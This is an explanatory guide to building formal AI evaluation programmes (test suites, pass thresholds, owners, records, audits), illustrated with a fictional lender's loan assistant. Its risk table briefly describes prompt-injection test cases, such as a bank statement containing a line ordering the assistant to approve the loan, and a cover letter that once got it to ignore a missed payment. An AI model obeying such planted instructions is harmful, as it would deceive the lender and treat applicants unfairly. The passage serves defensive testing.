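# Institutionalising AI evaluation: test suites, ownership and audit-ready processes

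## What it means to make AI evaluation a standing programme

AI evaluation is the planned measurement of how an AI model or system behaves, to help decide whether to buy a product, release a new version of it or keep it running. Most organisations begin informally, with someone typing in a few requests and judging the answers by eye. Such ad hoc testing leaves little that a colleague could reuse, because nobody fixes the inputs or scoring in advance or keeps the results in a usable form. A standing programme adds fixed sets of tests that named people own, run on a schedule and record well enough for an outsider to check. Teams develop such programmes gradually. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, 2026) identifies ten practices among nineteen practitioners, ranging from "vibe checks" to organisation-wide work on evaluation itself.

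The example is a fictional lender whose staff have built an assistant that reads loan applications, recommends approval, refusal or referral to a human underwriter, and writes an explanation for the applicant. The lender rents the assistant's language model from a supplier. All figures for the lender are invented.

### The basic terms

A model is the trained component that turns an input into an output, and a system is the whole product that contains it. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard* (2025) follows the OECD in defining an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The lender's system consists of the rented model, the prompt (the written instructions sent with each application), the lending policy the model consults, the tool that fetches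 credit records, and the settings. Testers call the exact version of all these together the system under test. If the lender swaps in a new lending policy, it has a new system to test, even though the model is the same.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines benchmarks as standardised tests that compare AI systems on a fixed set of tasks. Public benchmarks help the lender choose between suppliers, but they are poor evidence about its own product. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) gives four reasons. A benchmark task may be a weak proxy for the real work, as a bar exam is for legal reasoning. The model may have seen the test questions in training. Leading models may all score near the top, so the score no longer separates them. And a static test leaves out how people use the product. An organisation's own test suite, by contrast, is a versioned set of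 test items with scoring rules and pass thresholds, which the organisation runs as a unit. The lender would write its suite from its own applications and lending rules, and could include questions that no public benchmark contains, such as whether the assistant refers an application when a payslip is missing.

Testing, evaluation and audit are different activities, though the terms are often used as synonyms. Testing means running the system on chosen inputs and comparing its outputs with a criterion. Evaluation includes testing, but also choosing what to measure and interpreting the results for a decision. In an audit, someone independent of the work examines evidence against stated criteria. An auditor at the lender might ask for the test records and check that the staff followed their own procedure, without ever opening the assistant. Usage varies, and the *International AI Safety Report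 2026* also counts reviews of a model's performance as audits, including those that a company carries out internally.

Verification and validation are also easily confused. In the Australian standard, verification confirms that a system fulfils its specified requirements, and validation confirms that it fulfils the requirements of a particular intended use. Suppose the lender's specification requires explanations of under 200 words. The assistant could pass verification by meeting that limit every time, but fail validation because applicants still did not understand why the lender had refused them.

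### Informal and formal testing in the Australian standard

The Digital Transformation Agency, which sets digital policy for the Australian government, wrote its standard for government agencies. The standard lists statements of what an agency needs to do, each with criteria marked as required or recommended. It covers systems that an agency buys as well as those it builds, and the agency remains responsible when it hires a supplier. The standard serves as guidance for early experiments and pilots.

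The Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluate* chapter divides testing into informal and formal phases. Testing is formal when the system has a formal version and the outcome informs the decision whether to deploy it. The standard's statements on testing apply only to the formal phase.

A test is formal if it is run on a fixed version of the system and a decision depends on the result, regardless of how hard the testers worked. An expert who spends a week attacking a prototype that changes every afternoon has tested it informally. A team that runs three hundred items on a frozen version and files the score unread has not tested formally either, because no decision depended on the score. The distinction is useful because a third party can check both conditions by asking which version the team tested and which decision depended on the result. A formal test can still be a bad one, so the standard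 adds further criteria. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 26*, agencies must keep formal testing data separate from development data and give testers and developers a degree of independence from each other.

The standard also requires agencies to continue formal testing periodically after a system goes live. In June 2026 the Digital Transformation Agency published an addendum on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy. The addendum keeps all the earlier statements in force and adds continuous evaluation, with periodic review and re-validation. An international technical specification, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), also gives an overview of how to test AI systems.

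### Why AI is harder to test than ordinary software

Ordinary software mostly gives the same output for the same input, and a tester can write down the correct output beforehand. Language models break the first expectation by design. A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. It computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and the software then draws the next token at random, choosing token i with probability

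P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T is a setting called the temperature. Suppose that only two tokens are in play for the lender's assistant, "approve" with a score of 2 and "refer" with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1 the assistant approves 73% of the time. At 0.5 it approves 88% of the time, and as the temperature nears zero the higher score should always win.

Even at temperature zero, a hosted service can give different answers to the same request, because it processes many customers' requests together and the size of the batch slightly alters the arithmetic. *GYROval* (2026) reports an experiment by the company Thinking Machines Lab, which sent the same request 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. Special software made all 1,000 answers identical, but it slows a service by roughly a third, and hosted services do not guarantee identical answers.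 Setting the temperature to zero can also change the test result. In one worked example in *GYROval*, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 raised the expected result of a true/false test from 2/3 to 3/4. A lender that tests at 0 and operates at 1 is therefore not testing the system as its customers use it. The Digital Transformation Agency's answer is to repeat tests and set thresholds over many runs. Repetition matters because a system that mishandles an application one time in five has an 80% chance of passing a single run on it.

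Many tasks also have no single right answer. Two underwriters would explain the same refusal in different words, and both explanations could be good. *Statement 26* offers two ways to test a system without knowing the ideal answer. Baseline testing compares the system with a reference, such as an earlier version or the manual process it replaces. Metamorphic testing checks whether the output responds as it should to a change in the input. For example, changing only the applicant's name should not change the recommendation from the lender's assistant, and raising only the applicant's income should not turn an approval into a refusal.

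The last difficulty is that outside providers control when a hosted model changes. A software team normally chooses when to adopt a new version of a component. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) contrasts this with hosted language models, whose providers update the model, its safety policies and the systems that serve it without changing the endpoint, the address at which customers reach it. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) looked for changes by sending the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and tracking the probabilities returned. They flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or about 0.86 per endpoint per year.

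That figure should be treated with caution, because the researchers could not confirm the changes and their method cannot tell a new model from new hardware. All but three of the changes affected open-weight models, which anyone may host, and the 19 OpenAI endpoints showed none, so the risk depends a good deal on who serves the model. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reviewed the public documentation of nine model providers. All nine offered dated or versioned model names, but none gave outsiders a way to verify that the model now in service is the one in the published safety tests. One DeepSeek model name stayed the same through ten releases in nineteen months. The lender should ask for a dated version, but it will still need to rerun its tests.

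### The parts of a programme

A programme has six parts, and each supplies something that the next one needs.

| Part | What it receives | What it hands on |
|---|---|---|
| Test suite | Requirements, and failures that people have seen | Test items with scoring rules, under a version number |
| Pass rule | The suite, and the organisation's tolerance for error | A threshold, fixed before the run |
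| Owners | The suite and threshold, then each result | A decision to release, to hold back or to accept a known failure, with a name on it |
| Schedule | The owners' list of dates and of events that call for a run | Runs of the suite on a stated version of the system |
| Records | Inputs, outputs, scores, versions and decisions | An evidence trail, from which an outsider can reconstruct what happened |
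| Outside check | The evidence trail | Findings, which go back to the owners and into the suite |

At the lender, evaluation might start when a credit analyst pastes a self-employed decorator's file into the assistant. The assistant recommends refusal on the grounds that the applicant has no income history, although the file contains three years of tax returns. The analyst rewords the prompt, gets a sensible answer and moves on. This check was worth doing because it found a real fault, but the analyst saved neither the file nor the old prompt, and nobody knows whether the new prompt would work a second time or has made the answers for salaried applicants worse.

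To make the check formal, the analyst first writes down the construct, which is the quality the test should measure. In this case, every reason in an explanation must have support in the application file. The decorator's file goes into the suite to catch any regression, meaning the loss of something that used to work. A colleague adds forty other applications from self-employed people, which the prompt's author has not seen, and marks the facts in each. The team then freezes the system under test by recording the supplier's dated model name, the prompt version, the policy document, the tools and the settings. Before the test runs, the head of lending sets the threshold. The assistant will answer each of the forty new applications five times, and at least 196 of the 200 explanations must contain no unsupported reason.

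The first run yields 187, so the new version stays out of service. The analyst revises the prompt, and the colleague draws forty new applications because the analyst has now studied the old ones. The second run yields 198. The head of lending signs the release and sets the suite to run every month and whenever the supplier announces a change. Six months later, an internal auditor selects this release and traces it from the signature back to the individual explanations.

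The lender has learned only that this version seldom invents reasons when it writes to self-employed applicants, and does not yet know whether the refusals are right.

### The evaluation gap

Legal duties, above all in Europe, and the weakness of existing tests both give organisations reason to do this work. Lee Tiedrich, in *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* (2026), argues that current evaluations often fail to anticipate AI's real-world performance. Tiedrich wants evaluations that balance common standards with local needs, run throughout a system's life, use qualified examiners, suit each organisation's place in the supply chain and are developed through an open process. The post appeared on the OECD's AI policy site, with a disclaimer that it may not reflect the OECD's official views. Its forecasts of greater trust and lower costs are plausible, but it offers no measurements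 to support them.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, on which Tiedrich draws, provides better evidence for the gap itself. Many benchmarks do not measure the capability they name, good scores do not reliably predict behaviour in use, and testing before release cannot reveal every failure. In one study the report describes, language models trained to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. An organisation building a programme therefore has reason to test more carefully, but a suite that runs only before release will still have these limitations.

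Ho and colleagues take up that second point, arguing that AI governance needs continuing evaluation with a legal basis instead of one-off technical assessment. They open with the case of a law school whose licence for an AI product would have forbidden any "test or review" of it, until late negotiations removed the clause. They find that benchmarks, adversarial testing, impact assessments and audits cannot show that a system caused an outcome, so they call for pilots, randomised trials and routine quality checks of systems in use. In a Colorado trial of an AI tool for benefits staff, the reviewers liked the tool, but it did not deliver the time savings that the researchers had set out to test.

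Ho and colleagues answer the objection that evaluation will slow adoption by arguing that clear objectives make it cheaper to find out what works. This seems right for consequential systems but less certain for trivial ones. Their own evidence raises a harder problem, which is that many American agencies, legally required to measure performance since 1993, learned to set targets they could be sure of meeting. The Department of Homeland Security reported that its system for picking out suspicious travellers and cargo beat its target on every measure, but none of those measures covered accuracy or false alarms.

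## How teams test AI informally and begin to formalise it

Informal testing was routine before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. For *Deconstructing NLG Evaluation* (2022), Zhou, Daumé and colleagues interviewed 18 people who worked on text-generation software and surveyed another 61, most of them researchers. In the survey, 77% always or often examined the generated text by hand, but only 38% of those people regularly used a formal method. One interviewee read many samples and chose the system that seemed better overall.

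In *Beyond the Comfort Zone*, Nahar, Kästner and colleagues (2024) studied Microsoft teams building language models into products. They interviewed 26 people and received 332 survey responses, of which 182 concerned language models. Manual effort was a problem for 76.6% of respondents, 46.5% said that the choice of metrics tended to be ad hoc, and 36.3% reported that teams lacked proper evaluation mechanisms or used them inconsistently. Van der Maden and colleagues misreport two of these figures, writing that teams spend 76.6% of their effort on manual testing and that only 36.3% have proper mechanisms.

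At Microsoft, every team interviewed released new features to small groups first and needed approval from an internal Deployment Safety Board to ship any language-model feature. But the measurements behind these formal controls were often improvised, and one interviewee recalled many arguments over what counted as a bug.

Smaller companies have fewer resources for testing. *AlphaEval* (2026) includes a survey of 27 companies affiliated with a start-up accelerator. Seven had no explicit criteria for judging their product, and nine relied only on a few "golden samples" inspected by hand. Developers did the testing as a side task at 19 of the companies.

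### Ten practices among nineteen practitioners

Van der Maden and colleagues give the most detailed account of what such teams do. They interviewed the nineteen practitioners between February and May 2025. The participants worked in fields such as healthcare, law and education, at organisations ranging from fewer than five people to more than 500. Most of them built products on models they accessed through a supplier's interface, as the fictional lender does. The researchers sorted the responses into ten practices.

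| Kind of work | Practice | Participants, of 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Running evaluations | Exploratory "vibe checks" | 12 |
| | Collecting feedback from users | 17 |
| | Working with experts in the field | 15 |
| | Automated tests | 13 |
| Designing evaluations | Working out what to measure | 14 |
| | Choosing practical metrics | 14 |
| | Turning ad hoc tools into reusable ones | 11 |
| Organising the work | Agreeing on what evaluation is for | 13 |
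| | Documenting and sharing methods | 6 |
| | Arguing for time and money | 10 |

A vibe check is an unstructured trial of the system before anyone applies a formal measure. Twelve participants began this way, but only three could explain with any clarity what they did. Some vibe checks were quite orderly. A designer of a creative-writing assistant ran the same kind of prompt for different characters and entered marks in a large spreadsheet, but based them on personal judgement of whether each line sounded like a real person speaking.

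Other evaluation methods also had weaknesses. Many participants doubted the value of thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In legal research, for instance, an answer can go wrong in several ways, and a thumbs-down does not show which. Thirteen participants had tried automated tests, but only three were using a language model to grade outputs.

Documentation had the lowest count, with six participants. This is a serious weakness because a colleague cannot repeat a check that exists only in someone's memory. One team wrote "metric cards" with standard definitions of each measure and recorded why it had chosen them.

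### The results-actionability gap

Van der Maden and colleagues also identified five challenges. Ten participants struggled to agree on the aims of evaluation, thirteen struggled to define a good output, thirteen struggled to choose a method, and ten faced technical and staffing obstacles. The most common challenge, which affected seventeen of the nineteen participants, was what the researchers call the results-actionability gap, in which a team gathers evaluation data but cannot turn the findings into improvements.

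Their clearest example concerns groundedness, a measure of whether the documents supplied to the system support its answer. One participant's team chose it partly because it was the measure people rejected least, after a meeting in which colleagues discovered they had been talking about different things. The participant then asked what the team would do if the score came out at 0.5. The developers did not want to answer, and the most anyone offered was to "monitor for trends". Nobody would say whether a bad score would lead the company to withdraw the product.

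The researchers give two causes for the gap. The first is vague feedback. A young Black woman who tried one team's chatbot found it patronising, which the team had not noticed, but they could not tell from her comment whether to change the prompt, the length of the answers or something else. The second is that a low score does not show which component is at fault. The problem may lie in the prompt, the model, the search for relevant documents, or some combination of these. Six components with two possible settings each already give 2^6 = 64 combinations to test.

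The groundedness example does not fit either cause very well. Even if the developers had known which component was at fault, they would not have agreed on how low a score had to be before they acted. It therefore seems better to treat the gap as two problems, diagnosing the fault and deciding when to act.

Suppose the lender's assistant scores 0.5 on whether the reasons in its explanations are supported by the application file and the lending policy (the figures are invented). To diagnose the fault, the team could paste the correct policy passages into the prompt and run the same applications again. If the score rises to 0.9, the main fault is probably in the search for passages. Someone also has to decide, preferably before seeing the score, whether the lender should keep sending out the explanations in the meantime.

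Van der Maden and colleagues recommend three remedies, drawn from the more successful teams and from earlier research:

- Plan evaluation from the start, by writing down for each component its likeliest failure, how the team would detect it and what the team could adjust.
- Keep a shared log of observations, and meet briefly every week to update the criteria.
- Change one thing at a time, and record the effect before making the next change.

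These are sensible suggestions, but the researchers did not test them. Changing one thing at a time will also miss faults that arise only when two components interact, and it works poorly when scores vary between identical runs. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 builders of software agents, systems that write and repair code with little supervision. One builder ran the same model and surrounding software twice, got different scores, and so could not tell a design flaw from chance. Eighteen of the 20 had no reliable way to tell whether their agent's output was good. A team in that position should repeat its runs and check its scoring before it looks for a faulty component.

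### Whether manual judgement is a stage to outgrow

Van der Maden and colleagues argue that vibe checks, which one participant called "irreplaceable", are a necessary response to the nature of language models, and that researchers should support them instead of trying to replace them. They give four reasons. Suppliers build models for general use, but each product has particular needs. Outputs vary, and people can reasonably disagree about which is correct. Familiar metrics produce numbers that do not show how to fix a problem. New evaluation tools often take more time to learn than they seem to be worth.

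They contrast this view with the two earlier studies, which they read as treating manual judgement as a problem to be solved with better metrics. Those studies only partly support that reading. Nahar and colleagues describe manual testing as laborious and inefficient, and they favour automation. But they also recommend combining subjective and objective measures, and they report that teams kept human reviewers because language-model graders gave inconsistent verdicts.

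The case of Zhou and colleagues is even weaker. Van der Maden and colleagues quote an interviewee from that study on an "in-between phase", but the interviewee was talking about automatic metrics. Zhou and colleagues complained that researchers rarely describe how they did their manual reading. In their survey, 71% of respondents considered inspection by practitioners reliable.

OpenAI more clearly opposes informal testing. *Evaluation best practices* lists "vibe-based evals", meaning reliance on the impression that a system seems to be working, among the practices to avoid. Anthropic takes a middle position in an engineering guide, which accepts that manual testing and intuition can take a team surprisingly far but warns that they begin to fail once an agent is in use and growing. Teams often discover the problem when users complain that the agent feels worse after a change.

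None of the interview studies can establish whether vibe checks are necessary. Van der Maden and colleagues found their nineteen participants through professional networks, social media and conferences, and relied on what those people said they did. Such a sample can show that vibe checks exist and why some people value them, but teams may also keep using them because they lack time or staff. This is quite plausible given the start-ups that left testing to busy developers. The researchers, several of whom come from design and human-computer interaction, acknowledge that their backgrounds shaped their emphasis on the social side of the work.

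The Microsoft study is larger but has a similar weakness. Nahar and colleagues emailed 12,878 people, and fewer than 3% responded. Almost everyone who had tried scheduled automatic evaluation found it useful, but they were judging their own practices, and the researchers did not measure whether the products improved. To decide between the two views, someone would have to compare both styles of testing on the same system.

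In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) suggest that human involvement may endure as a deliberate design choice. Among the 31 respondents with deployed agents who answered their question on evaluation methods, 74% relied on human checks and 52% used a language model as a grader. However, the 74% includes experts who approve an agent's actions while it is in use. An underwriter who reads each refusal before it goes out guards against a mistake in that refusal, but the lender may still know very little about how the system performs overall.

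Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence, in *From Feelings to Metrics*, that informal judgement detects something real. They surveyed 51 volunteers, 82% of whom had vibe-tested a model, and collected 40 public comparisons of models. They concluded that people adapt both what they ask and how they judge the answer to their own needs. To imitate this, the researchers rewrote standard coding problems for imagined users, such as a beginner, and had language models judge the answers from that user's point of view. For the beginner, one model's win rate over another rose from 9% on the original problems to 94% on the personalised ones. When the problems were reworded without being personalised, it was 8%. Because the judges were language models and the tasks were short, this does not prove what real beginners would prefer, but it does suggest that a general test can favour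 the wrong product for a particular user.

The same result is a reason for caution about vibe checks, because testers often differ from users. *The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues, 2017) reports that a Google team relied on its own use of its product, which gave no protection to users unlike the team. The team behind the supposedly patronising chatbot had the same problem. At the lender, a credit analyst will understand explanations that most applicants find unclear.

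Manual testing is also often confused with informal testing in this argument. Under the Australian standard's definition, an underwriter who scores 200 explanations by hand may be running a formal test, while the groundedness score was not a formal test because no decision depended on it. The present evidence suggests that vibe checks are a good way to discover what needs testing but a poor basis for deciding to release a product. Many of the participants seem to have thought so too, since eleven of the nineteen were trying to make their methods reusable.

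### The steps from a vibe check to a repeatable test

OpenAI describes evaluation as a cycle of specifying, measuring and improving, but says that definitive processes for tests tailored to one organisation's work "have yet to emerge". The interviews still suggest a workable order of steps.

The first step is to write down the reaction and the reason for it. One participant kept a list of "quality markers", noting what he liked or disliked in each output, and later used the list as criteria. At the lender, an underwriter might find a refusal letter evasive, then realise that it never names the fact that decided the case. The underwriter could then write the criterion "names the deciding fact", which another person can check.

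Next, the team keeps the inputs fixed and varies the system. Another participant used his first impressions to decide what to look for, then generated a larger set of answers with different models, prompts and settings, and put them in a spreadsheet for users to rate. The team then has to agree on what the ratings mean. If two underwriters disagree about whether a letter names the deciding fact, the criterion probably needs rewording. A team can do all of this by hand, but building a full test suite from these observations takes further work.

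Fewer teams go on to make evaluation routine and automate it. At Microsoft, 48.7% of respondents had adopted team standards for evaluation, 33.8% had adopted clear scoring rubrics, and 29.6% ran automatic evaluations on a schedule. A course from Anthropic describes the final stage, in which tests run automatically on a schedule and whenever someone changes the agent's instructions, and the team responsible adds a test after each failure in service.

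Formalising evaluation also requires teams to change their expectations. One Microsoft interviewee said that engineers tended to treat an evaluation like an ordinary software test, in which every item must pass, when 63 failures on a benchmark might just show the system's limits. A team that demands a perfect score may end up removing the difficult items.

### Scoring progress with the ML Test Score

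Breck and colleagues at Google devised a rubric to measure how far a team has formalised its testing. It contains 28 tests, seven in each of four areas: data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring. A team earns nothing for an informal check that nobody writes down, half a point for running a test by hand and documenting and distributing the results, and a full point if a system runs the test automatically and repeatedly.

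The team adds up the points in each area, and its final score is the lowest of the four totals:

final score = min(data, model, infrastructure, monitoring)

Suppose the lender earns 4 points for data, 3.5 for the model, 3 for infrastructure and 0.5 for monitoring. Its final score is the lowest of the four, 0.5, which under the rubric means the system may have serious holes in its reliability. More work on data would not raise that score. Breck and colleagues chose the minimum because they considered all four areas important, though they recognised that it would hide some of an individual's efforts.

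Under this rule, a team that ran all 28 tests by hand and documented them would earn 3.5 points in every area, and so 3.5 overall. That falls in the range above 3 and up to 5, which the rubric describes as showing "strong levels of automated testing and monitoring", even though the team would have automated none of the tests.

When Breck and colleagues went through the rubric with 36 Google teams, it proved useful as a checklist. One team discovered a thousand lines of untested code that prepared the data for its model. Another realised it could not tell if its worldwide service was making poor predictions in a single country. Even at Google, no test on the list was used by more than 80% of the teams.

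The list is dated because Breck and colleagues wrote it mainly for teams that continually train their own models on labelled data. Several of the tests, such as checking that someone has tuned the training settings, make little sense for a lender that rents its model. The lender could still apply the scoring rule to its own list, but it should count the manual and automated points separately.

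## Building a test suite from observed failures and requirements

A test suite has to draw on requirements as well as observed failures, because a team's notes on what it dislikes in its assistant's answers cover only faults that someone has already seen. A lender may never have caught its assistant refusing an applicant because of their religion, but it still needs a test for that, since even one such refusal would be serious.

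*Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhiyin Zhou, 2026) sorts risks into six categories and attaches tests to each. *Acceptance-Test-Driven Evaluation Protocols for Business-Centric LLM Systems* (Liang, 2026) bases tests on what the organisation needs and has the team write them before changing the system. Both methods turn later failures into new tests.

There is little evidence for either method. Zhou drew on earlier literature and experience with one assistant in clinical research software. Liang proposes an experiment comparing the method with two common ways of working, but reports no results. The steps below combine the two methods. All the lender's figures are invented.

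### From failures to requirements

The lender first collects failures from testers' notes, underwriters' corrections and applicants' complaints. For each one it saves the application file, the output and the system version, because nobody can turn a complaint into a test without the input that caused it. Liang would also record the type of task, the risk level, the affected user group and how people settled any dispute over the right answer.

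Next, the team groups the failures by cause. Suppose it has 25 wrong refusals. The team reads the files and finds that the assistant misread the applicant's income in 14 cases and used an out-of-date lending policy in seven. In the other four, the assistant was right to refer the application, but the screen cut off the recommendation and the underwriter took it for a refusal. These causes need different repairs, so grouping them all as "wrong refusals" would be of little use. Zhou divides a system into three layers for this purpose: the filters that enforce policy, the software that builds prompts and retrieves documents, and the surrounding product. Each test should target the layer most directly responsible for the risk, although some failures involve several layers.

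The team then names the construct. "Reads income correctly" is too loose, since one person may mean income before tax and another income after it. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, issued in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, contains advice agreed by government AI institutes from nine countries and the EU. It recommends defining the construct precisely, stating what it excludes, and measuring any component skills separately. The lender might define the construct as stating gross monthly income from every job documented in the file, excluding overtime. The component skills would be finding the right documents, reading the figures and doing the arithmetic.

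Choosing a construct also raises the question of construct validity, or whether a test measures what its users think it measures. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives the example of people claiming that a model can reason mathematically when the benchmark measured only its accuracy on maths problems. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) recommends keeping the criterion, such as correctness, separate from the metric, the formula that puts a number on it. A team that confuses the two cannot check whether the metric suits the criterion.

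The lender's planned test has a serious problem of this kind. It would check that the assistant never cites a prohibited ground for refusal, such as religion or ethnic origin, but this measures only the wording of the explanation. An assistant could mark down every applicant with a foreign-sounding name, give "affordability" as the reason each time, and still pass. Equal treatment is a separate construct and needs its own test.

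Each construct then becomes a written requirement, which Liang calls an acceptance contract. It states what the system must and must not do, how the team will measure this, and who answers for the remaining risk. A registry lists each requirement with an identifier, an owner, a severity, a threshold and a review date.

### From requirements to test items

Suppose an applicant in one of the income items earns 600 a week in one job and 400 a month in another. The correct monthly income is

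600 × 52 / 12 + 400 = 3,000

An assistant that multiplies the weekly wage by four will answer 2,800. If it overlooks the second job it will answer 2,600, and if it makes both mistakes it will answer 2,400. The item's writer chose numbers that make these answers different, so a wrong answer shows which mistake the assistant probably made.

Zhou uses the term "golden set" for a collection of representative questions with reference answers or required facts. Experts write the answers or take them from authoritative documents. For written output, the test checks for particular facts and contradictions instead of exact wording.

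Liang has the team write tests that the current system fails, or cannot pass reliably, before anyone tries to improve it. The team then changes the prompt, the document search or whatever else is at fault, and releases the new version once the tests pass. It helps to see each test fail first, because a test that has never failed may be unable to detect the fault. However, a suite made up entirely of items the system once failed will understate the system's performance in ordinary service, so the lender should add many routine applications.

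The choice of grader depends on what is being measured. A program can grade the income items by comparing two numbers, but judging an explanation takes a person or a language model. The network warns that deciding to automate grading can push evaluators towards qualities that are easy to score automatically and away from the ones they care about. It recommends checking automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. Carro and colleagues add that a model grader should ideally come from a different family from the model under test, since models tend to give higher scores to output like their own.

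The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), an American civil rights organisation, tested how language models recommend homes to buyers. Its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) reports that manual checks found invented content and faulty prompt templates that automated scoring had missed. NFHA also warns that a supplier may withdraw the grader model, which would break the test. The lender should therefore keep a set of explanations that underwriters have already scored, so that it can use them to check any replacement grader.

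Next the team sets the protocol, the full procedure for running the test. The lender's protocol covers the prompt and settings, the number of runs per item, the scoring instructions and what happens when the assistant returns no answer. The network advises starting with small runs to find bugs, and reading transcripts, especially of failures. If the assistant gives the right income but the grading program cannot read a figure with a comma, the team has to repair the program.

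Finally, the lender gives the suite a version number. In the network's example scheme, going from 1.0.0 to 2.0.0 marks a significant design change, to 1.1.0 an addition or adjustment, and to 1.0.1 a bug fix. Even a bug fix can alter the score, for example by correcting a wrong reference answer, so the lender should rescore its saved outputs before comparing old results with new ones. Liang would also version the thresholds and require a reason for any change, because relaxing a threshold can matter as much as changing the model.

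### The requirement-to-test matrix

A matrix links each requirement to the items that test it. The lender's first version might look like this.

| Requirement | Items | Correct result | Grader | Where to look first after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1. State gross monthly income correctly | 200 | Within 1% of the underwriter's figure | Program | Document reading, then arithmetic |
| R2. Never cite a prohibited ground for refusal | 300 | No such ground in the explanation | Word search, with a person reading a sample | Prompt and output filter |
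| R3. Give the same recommendation when only a protected characteristic changes | 100 pairs, taken from the R2 items | Both files receive the same recommendation | Program | Model and prompt |
| R4. Name the fact that decided the case | 100 explanations | The explanation names the fact the underwriter marked | Language model, checked against underwriters | Prompt, then search for policy passages |
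| R5. Never reveal another applicant's details | None yet | | | |

The lender can use the matrix to trace a failed item to a requirement and then to a likely cause. Suppose the developers run 140 of the income items and 16 answers are wrong. Eleven of the 16 equal weekly pay multiplied by four, so the developers move the calculation from the prompt to an ordinary program.

One fault can also break two requirements. If the assistant misreads an income, its explanation may name the wrong deciding fact, in which case the item fails R4 as well as R1. The team can test R4 separately by supplying the correct income and generating the explanation again.

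The matrix also shows gaps. R5 has no test, so the lender cannot tell whether the system meets it until someone writes one. A test that belongs to no row is either wasted effort or checks a requirement the lender forgot to write down.

### The kinds of test a suite holds

Zhou's six categories are a useful check on whether a suite has missed a whole type of risk. The last column applies them to the lender.

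| Risk | Tests | Example at the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Factual errors and omissions | Golden sets, and checks that the system retrieved the right documents | A file with two jobs and a known income |
| Harmful or out-of-scope advice | Requests the system should refuse or redirect | An applicant asks how to hide a debt |
| Privacy and security | Invented personal details planted in the data, and documents containing hostile instructions | A bank statement with a line ordering the assistant to approve the loan |
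| Bias and unfairness | Pairs of inputs that differ in one characteristic | Two identical files, one from an applicant born abroad |
| Instability under change | A frozen set of important cases, run on each new version | The self-employed decorator's file |
| Adversarial use and misuse | Attacks that testers have found, kept for reuse | A cover letter that once persuaded the assistant to ignore a missed payment |

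Within each category, typical cases test how the system handles routine work, while edge cases test the limits of a rule. The lender's 200 income items include 110 typical applications and 50 edge cases, such as parental leave or a mid-month job change. The other 40 are regression tests, made up of the 14 files on which the assistant misread income and 26 variations on them. The variations are needed because a developer can fix a prompt so narrowly that it works only for the original file.

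For a privacy test, the lender could plant a fictional applicant's account number in its data and ask the system for it in several ways. If the number appears in anyone else's explanation, the test fails. Zhou would also check that the system's logs contain enough detail to investigate an incident without exposing personal data.

Bias test results need more careful interpretation because the assistant's answers vary between runs, so one mismatched pair may be due to chance. The lender should therefore also run identical files twice, and check whether the altered pairs produce mismatched answers more often than the identical files do. The altered pairs make up 200 of the 300 items for R2. Another 60 are ordinary refusals, and 40 are designed to elicit a prohibited reason, for example with a letter in which the applicant asks whether their nationality counted against them.

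Zhou describes adversarial testing as having two stages. During exploration, or red-teaming, people or programs look for inputs that make the system break its rules. During consolidation, the team turns some of the successful attacks into repeatable tests. Consolidation is easy to automate, but exploration remains partly manual, and a suite that only replays old attacks will not find new ones.

The developers should not see every item. Liang recommends rotating holdout sets, which are hidden items that the team replaces from time to time, because a team can fit its system too closely to tests it knows. The lender hides 60 of its income items and leaves 140 open. After the repair, the assistant gets 138 of the open items right (99%) but only 51 of the hidden ones (85%). If the two groups contain the same mix of cases and the gap is too large to be chance, the developers have probably fitted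 the prompt to the open items. The lender should report the hidden score separately, because the combined score of 189 out of 200 would conceal the problem.

### What the official guidance covers

NIST released the first public draft of AI 800-2, its voluntary guidance on automated benchmark evaluations, on 30 January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as preliminary practices for technical staff, in three parts: setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. Comments closed on 31 March, and the network was still linking to the draft in July, when it published a complementary document.

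Both documents begin with the purpose of the evaluation. According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), under the draft, evaluators should state what capability they are measuring and how they will use the measurement, and record whether each benchmark measures that capability directly or serves as a proxy. The network also advises them to read the test items, check that the difficulty suits the purpose, and look for signs that models have trained on the questions. To check a public benchmark on financial documents, the lender could run its own income items on two or three candidate models and see whether the models rank in the same order as on the benchmark.

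The network distinguishes between scoring outputs and generating them when it discusses comparability. Evaluators should always score every model by the same rules, but whether they should also give every model the same prompt depends on what they want to find out. The lender should adapt the prompt to each model when comparing two rented models to see which could serve it better, but keep the prompt the same when checking whether a supplier's update has changed the assistant.

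Capability elicitation means adapting prompts and settings to draw out what a model can do. The network warns that testers often tune on the same items they use for the final result. It suggests setting aside two to five items for exploration, 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation, with no overlap. The lender's 60 hidden items are 30% of its income set, which is within the suggested range for final evaluation. But the network offers these shares only as a rule of thumb, because the absolute number of items in a set is usually what matters.

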